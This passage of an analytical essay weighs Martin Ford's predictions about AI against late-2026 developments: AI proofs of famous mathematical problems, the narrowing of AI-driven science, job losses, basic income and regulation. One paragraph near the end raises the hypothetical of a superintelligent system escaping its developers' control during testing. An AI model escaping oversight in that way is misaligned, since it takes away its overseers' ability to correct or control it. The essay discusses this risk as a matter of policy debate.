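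The prediction about money failed quickly. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training the language model GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and larger networks continued to improve. Ford was partly right about the need for new ideas, because companies also began training models to reason at length before answering. But they applied this training to very large networks, whereas Ford had expected other approaches to replace scaling. AI systems also remain brittle, as Google's mammography software was when given new scans.

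Ford forecast that AGI was at least decades away. According to Garbarino, most of the experts Ford surveyed put it at least half a century off. The forecast is hard to judge because people still disagree about what would count as AGI, but the reasoning behind it looks much weaker after AI's results in mathematics in late 2026.

### Two famous problems in two weeks

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said Claude was far ahead of him by the end (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

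Twelve days later Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace because the rotation maps it into itself. A Hilbert space is a version of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions, and a bounded linear operator is a well-behaved kind of transformation of it. For decades mathematicians had wanted to know whether every such operator has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has none, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

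In mathematics, the publisher's promise of machines that solve problems humans cannot is now close to the truth.

### Why mathematics moves faster than the laboratory

Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Nobody could read all of that, but Lean's community certified it the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, which is much less work than checking the proof.

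Reliable checking that takes few resources also helps an AI find the answer. It can try an argument, learn that a step fails and try again thousands of times, using only computing power. Developers can then train the next model on the attempts that worked.

In a laboratory, each attempt uses time and materials. The A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day, each with four hours at full temperature in the furnace. Even then, experts disagreed about what the X-ray patterns showed, and the correction appeared more than two years after the original paper. GNoME falls between the two, because a computer can check its crystals, but only approximately. When Merchant and colleagues applied a more accurate calculation to the new crystals with two or three elements, 84% still looked stable.

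Medicine is slower still. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, because computers could not shorten the two-year wait to see who developed cancer. Drug trials require similar waits. The proofs are therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will deliver the medicines and clean energy that Ford hopes for, though they show that a lack of machine reasoning is less of an obstacle than he thought.

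They also raise the question, asked in Dædalus' *AI & Science* (2026), of whether future research will include discoveries that humans don't understand. A 17-million-line proof comes close to that. But Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 76,000-line version that followed within five days, so people may yet learn a good deal from the proof.

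### Does AI broaden or narrow science?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. But AI research covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower, whereas AI should help scientists explore more widely if it is a general tool, as Ford argues. AI research also led to 22% less engagement between scientists, which suggests that many of them were working on the same popular problems without building on one another's results.

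Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not account for all the extra papers. More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries, and the count can't show whether AI has reversed the long decline in research productivity. The narrowing is easier to explain, because AI works best where data are plentiful, as they were for AlphaFold. Most of the papers in the study predate the strongest current models, which can work with less specialized data, so the pattern may change. If it doesn't, AI will help least with neglected diseases and other subjects on which few people have collected data.

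## How does Ford weigh the benefits against lost jobs and other harms?

Ford thinks the benefits of AI will outweigh the harms, mainly because of what it can do for science and medicine. He told ModernCTO that he was "essentially an optimist" and that people should embrace the technology while facing up to its problems. In *A Wary Futurist's Take On Robots And The Future of Work* (2017), he had written that technology has always, on balance, made people better off, and that he was optimistic AI would do the same.

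But Ford doesn't treat a good outcome as certain. Asked on the FUTURES Podcast why he was so confident, he called it "my hope and my belief" and warned that if governments did nothing, many people, perhaps most, could end up worse off. He was blunter in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* in October 2021, where he called the dystopian outcome "the default, if we don't intervene". So for Ford, faster science is not enough. According to Garbarino, he sees distributing the gains as the greatest economic challenge from AI.

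### Star Trek or The Matrix

Ford ends *Rule of the Robots* with a choice between two fictional futures. In *Star Trek*, technology has ended poverty, cured most diseases and repaired the environment, and people without traditional jobs spend their time on things they find rewarding. In *The Matrix*, intelligent machines keep most people in a simulated world without their knowledge.

Ford told the FUTURES Podcast he fears that people who see no way to get ahead will retreat into virtual reality, video games or drugs, though he doesn't expect machines to enslave anyone. If most of the income went to a few people, this retreat could happen even if AI delivered every medical advance he hopes for.

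He thought the world was heading for something between the two and would shift toward *Star Trek*. His evidence for the shift was thin. He cited growing interest in universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and Andrew Yang's US presidential campaign, which had promoted it.

### The other harms on his list

Ford has written most about jobs, but he names several other dangers:

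- **Deepfakes:** fabricated audio or video that seems real. He imagines one that ruins a politician just before an election.
- **Surveillance:** police in Indiana used Clearview AI's facial recognition to identify a gunman in 20 minutes, although he had never been arrested and had no driver's license. The case helped set off a dispute about privacy.
- **Bias:** software that screens job applicants or informs criminal courts has treated people differently by race or gender.
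- **Cyberattacks:** attackers have more to aim at as more devices go online and run without human oversight. Ford expects both attackers and defenders to use AI.
- **Autonomous weapons:** drones could select and kill people without a human authorizing it. He told The Irish Times that distrust between the major powers made their development nearly certain.

He ranked superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, well below these harms. He accepted that people might lose control of such a system and was glad some researchers were working on the problem. But he told the FUTURES Podcast that superintelligence was decades away, perhaps 50 or 100 years, and that worrying about it too much would distract the public from harms that were already happening.

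### How lost jobs could become lost customers

Ford's argument about jobs has four steps:

1. Machines take over routine, predictable work. The Irish Times article cites studies suggesting that up to half of American workers do such work. Office workers may be more exposed than manual workers, because replacing them takes only software, while replacing a warehouse worker takes an expensive robot.
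2. Many of these workers can't move to safer jobs. Ford thinks the safest work requires creativity, close relationships with people, or dexterity in unpredictable places, as with nurses and electricians. He doubts that many truck drivers will become robotics engineers or care assistants.
3. Wages fall even where jobs survive. If software supplies the skill, a company can replace an experienced employee with someone on the minimum wage.
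4. Workers are also customers. If they lose their income, companies have fewer people to sell to, however cheaply the machines produce.

Each company gains by replacing its own workers, but the resulting loss of customers hurts all companies, and none can prevent it alone. Ford compares this to overfishing. Each boat does best by catching as much as it can, even when every captain knows the fish are running out, so only a collective rule can save the stock.

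The weakest step in Ford's argument is the last one, that a market economy would stop working for lack of customers. The wages a company saves become profit, which its owners can spend or invest. ModernCTO's host, Joel Beasley, suggested that this spending would create new jobs. Ford replied that the suppliers would be automating too, and asked how the money would ever reach a former McDonald's worker. That is a good answer about jobs, but it doesn't show that a market economy would stop working, because companies could go on producing for the people who own the machines. The result would be extremely unequal, which is a strong reason to redistribute income.

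A deep recession seems more plausible than a complete breakdown. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* reports that the top 10% of American earners accounted for nearly half of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. Many of them are professionals whose work AI can increasingly do. Ford told Quartz that if this group lost a good part of its income, the effect on the economy would be massive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, most of them kept their jobs and worked from home.

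### Why many economists expect new jobs

Ford acknowledges that many economists disagree with him, and two centuries of history support their view. Machines displaced weavers and farm workers, yet employment grew. Garbarino notes that about half of American workers were in agriculture in the late 1800s, compared with 1% or 2% today. Factories hired many former farm workers, and when manufacturing declined, services grew to employ nearly 80% of workers.

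David Autor, an economist at MIT, thinks AI could help ordinary workers in particular by letting people with middling qualifications make decisions that now require an expert. He thinks this would create better jobs for the middle class. According to Quartz, he has also calculated that 60% of today's jobs did not exist 80 years ago.

Ford agrees that new jobs will appear, but he doubts that there will be enough of them or that the people who lose routine work will be able to do them. Farm workers could move into factories because the new machines still needed human operators, who could learn the work fairly quickly. Ford argues that AI competes with the ability to think and learn, so it may also take over much of the new work. This is a serious difference from earlier machines, but it doesn't prove that people will run out of useful things to do, and Ford can't say when the historical pattern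 of new jobs replacing lost ones will break.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Robin Hanson Reviews Rise of the Robots*, was much less patient with the original edition of that book. He summed up Ford as believing that "dumb robots specialized for particular jobs" are reason enough to panic, and according to the review's subtitle, Ford sees omens of catastrophe in technology demonstrations. Demonstrations can mislead, because they show that a machine can do something once under good conditions, while a company needs it to work cheaply all day.

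One of Ford's examples has since moved from demonstration to use. He told ModernCTO that Amazon still needed people in its warehouses because robots couldn't pick varied items off a shelf. In *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, an excerpt from his revised book that *In These Times* published in August 2026, Ford writes that robots now do this in Amazon's most advanced facilities, and that the company has more than a million robots. That answers part of Hanson's complaint. But the number of robots doesn't show how many jobs have been lost, and Amazon had spent years hiring people while it added robots.

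Hanson also objected that Ford's basic income would help only poor Americans. This objection has become more pressing now that AI can do office work that rich countries send abroad. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, names Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines as countries where many people work in exposed industries such as customer service. A basic income for Americans would not help these workers. Ford hopes that AI-driven innovation will reduce global poverty, but call center workers could lose their jobs long before that happens.

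### A basic income paid from profits

Ford's main remedy is a universal basic income. He would start with a very small payment and raise it as the problem grew. In the World Economic Forum's *The radical solution to robots taking our jobs* (2015), he said the income should be enough to survive on but not enough to make people stop working. He expected most recipients to want more and to work part-time, start a business or take a traditional job.

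The money would come from taxes on business profits and other income from capital. Ford rejects a tax on robots specifically because nobody can define a robot, or automation, clearly enough. He describes his proposed taxes as a replacement for wages that companies no longer pay, so the taxes need not leave companies worse off.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company spends $100 million a year on wages, then replaces all its workers with machines that cost $40 million a year. The government could tax away $50 million of the $60 million saved, and the company would still be $10 million better off. But the former workers would share $50 million instead of $100 million. Lower prices might make up some of the difference, and the government could also tax the company that makes the machines. The tax would preserve some of people's purchasing power without fully replacing their wages.

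A universal payment is also expensive, and Quartz puts the cost of $10,000 a year for each American at about $3 trillion. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, objects that a UBI would send money to the same people it taxes. He also calls replacing all other welfare with UBI a "terrible idea," because people with severe health conditions need more help than others. The second objection applies only to versions of UBI that replace all other welfare. Ford told ModernCTO that he had in mind a supplement to what people earn, and that governments already know how to send out checks.

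He prefers this to a government job guarantee, which would need a large bureaucracy to find work for everyone and manage them. He thinks much of the work would be pointless and that the people most in need, such as those living on the street, would often be unable to do it.

Experiments have tested how individuals respond to free money, but they can't test Ford's argument about demand. In the largest randomized American trial, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 lower-income households between 2020 and 2023. According to Quartz, recipients spent the money mostly on basic needs and became more financially stable, but their physical health did not improve significantly. A thousand households are too few to affect sales across an economy.

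Several heads of AI companies have taken up similar ideas. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that large and permanent job losses would probably require long-term income support. Sam Altman of OpenAI no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough and wants citizens to own a stake in the wealth that AI creates.

### What if the harms come first?

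Ford doubts that governments will act in time. He told Quartz that persuading politicians to pass a UBI would be "extraordinarily difficult", and he told ModernCTO that it would probably take a crisis. The United States created Social Security and unemployment insurance during the Great Depression. Ford found some hope in the pandemic stimulus payments, which showed that the government could send people money quickly.

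Ford is optimistic, but he says that a good outcome depends on policies that he expects to arrive only after serious damage. He told Quartz that AI may be able to replace office workers before it is good enough to produce large economic gains. If mass unemployment then caused a recession, progress in AI could slow, and people might never get the benefits he expects for science.

The slow pace of drug development makes the job losses more worrying. A company can replace customer service staff as soon as the software works, but a new drug still has to go through years of trials. People who lose their jobs early may therefore wait a long time for the medical benefits Ford describes.

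### Can governments regulate uses and leave research free?

Ford wants more investment in AI research and no limits on the research itself. He would regulate only applications, through a specialist agency like the FDA or the Federal Aviation Administration. This would let scientists keep developing AI while regulators dealt with the uses that can hurt people.

The separation works well for bias, because an agency could test a program for screening job applicants before any employer used it, without slowing research on proteins. It works less well for weapons. Ford himself says a deadly drone need be no more intelligent than an iPhone, and that small groups could adapt drones sold in shops. Once researchers have published the necessary methods, a regulator has few ways to stop people from misusing them.

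Scientific work poses a different problem because the same use of AI can produce both the benefit and the harm. In 2021, Ford considered creative scientists relatively safe from automation, which fits his doubts about scaling at the time.

In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff report answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all the respondents answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

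The survey measures expectations, not lost positions, and worried people may have been more likely to answer it. Ford could fairly add that he said "relatively safe", and that universities may still want mathematicians to choose problems and explain the results. But if the respondents are right, no regulator could allow the proofs while preventing their effect on careers. A basic income would replace part of a mathematician's salary but not provide a research post.

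The most serious challenge to Ford's separation is the view that a sufficiently powerful AI could be dangerous while its developers are still building and testing it, before anyone sells or uses it. Ford explained this view to ModernCTO and named the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), as its best-known advocate. If a system more capable than people escaped its developers' control at that stage, it would be too late to work out how to control it, and an agency that examined only finished applications would not yet have examined it.

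Ford's main answer was that researchers had time to learn how to control superintelligence, because he thought it was probably at least 50 years away, though he allowed that it might be 20. That answer is much weaker if powerful systems are close. His argument about competition between countries holds up better. He argues that countries won't ban autonomous weapons because each fears that the others will cheat, and the same fear would make it hard to limit AI research. But this shows only that limits would be difficult to agree on, not that they are unnecessary.

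The FDA, Ford's own model, steps in before a drug is ready for sale. A company must clear its plans with the agency before it first tests a new drug in people, but chemists can do most of their earlier work freely. As a compromise, an AI agency could similarly leave most research alone and review only the development of the most powerful systems. That would go further than Ford proposed but keep most of the freedom he wants for science.

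### What Ford says in 2026

Ford's public statements in 2026 are mostly about jobs. He said in *A new edition of "Rise of the Robots"* that the revised book would examine the economic effects of AI and how people can adapt. According to the publisher's description of the revised *Rise of the Robots* (2026), more training and education won't solve the problem, and society must choose between broad prosperity and catastrophic inequality. The outline of his Breaking Math Podcast interview, *Rise of the Robots* (2026), lists chapters on job losses, basic income and skilled trades, but none on scientific discovery.

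Ford discusses medicine in the *In These Times* excerpt as work that AI could take over. He cites Microsoft's claim that its diagnostic system is up to four times more accurate than doctors on particularly difficult cases. He uses the system as an example of a specialized tool that can do a professional's work, though in *Rule of the Robots* he might have presented it as good news for patients.

Ford now puts much less emphasis on the benefits that once justified his optimism, but this doesn't mean he has given up his hopes for science. *Rise of the Robots* was about jobs, and interviewers naturally asked him about it. He still calls AI the most important technological force of the coming decades.

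Ford used to say that AGI was decades away. He now writes that many leading experts expect it within about five years, while others think progress may stall without new breakthroughs. He doesn't choose between these views, because he thinks much work can be automated without AGI. Most jobs are specialized, so a machine could do an accountant's work without being able to cook or drive.

In June he told the Danish newspaper Børsen, in an interview republished as Puls Biznesu's *Początek końca kapitalizmu?* (2026), that a significant part of society would inevitably be unable to find traditional work in the long run. He said this could be the beginning of the end of capitalism and might come sooner than people expect. An August interview, *Rise of the Robots: Martin Ford on AI, Jobs and Basic Income* (2026), adds the condition that AI won't take most jobs until models can learn on the job. New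 employees improve with each week of experience, but developers usually finish training a model before customers use it.

Employment figures don't yet show losses on the scale Ford fears. The firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 87,000 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and May 2026, according to Mureithi. That is a small share of a workforce of more than 160 million, though the count leaves out people whom companies never hired. The technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026) argues in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* that AI has so far made workers miserable more often than it has replaced them.

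Labor's share of income fits Ford's argument better. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Ford has long predicted that income would shift from workers to the owners of machines, but the figure alone can't show how much of the decline AI caused.
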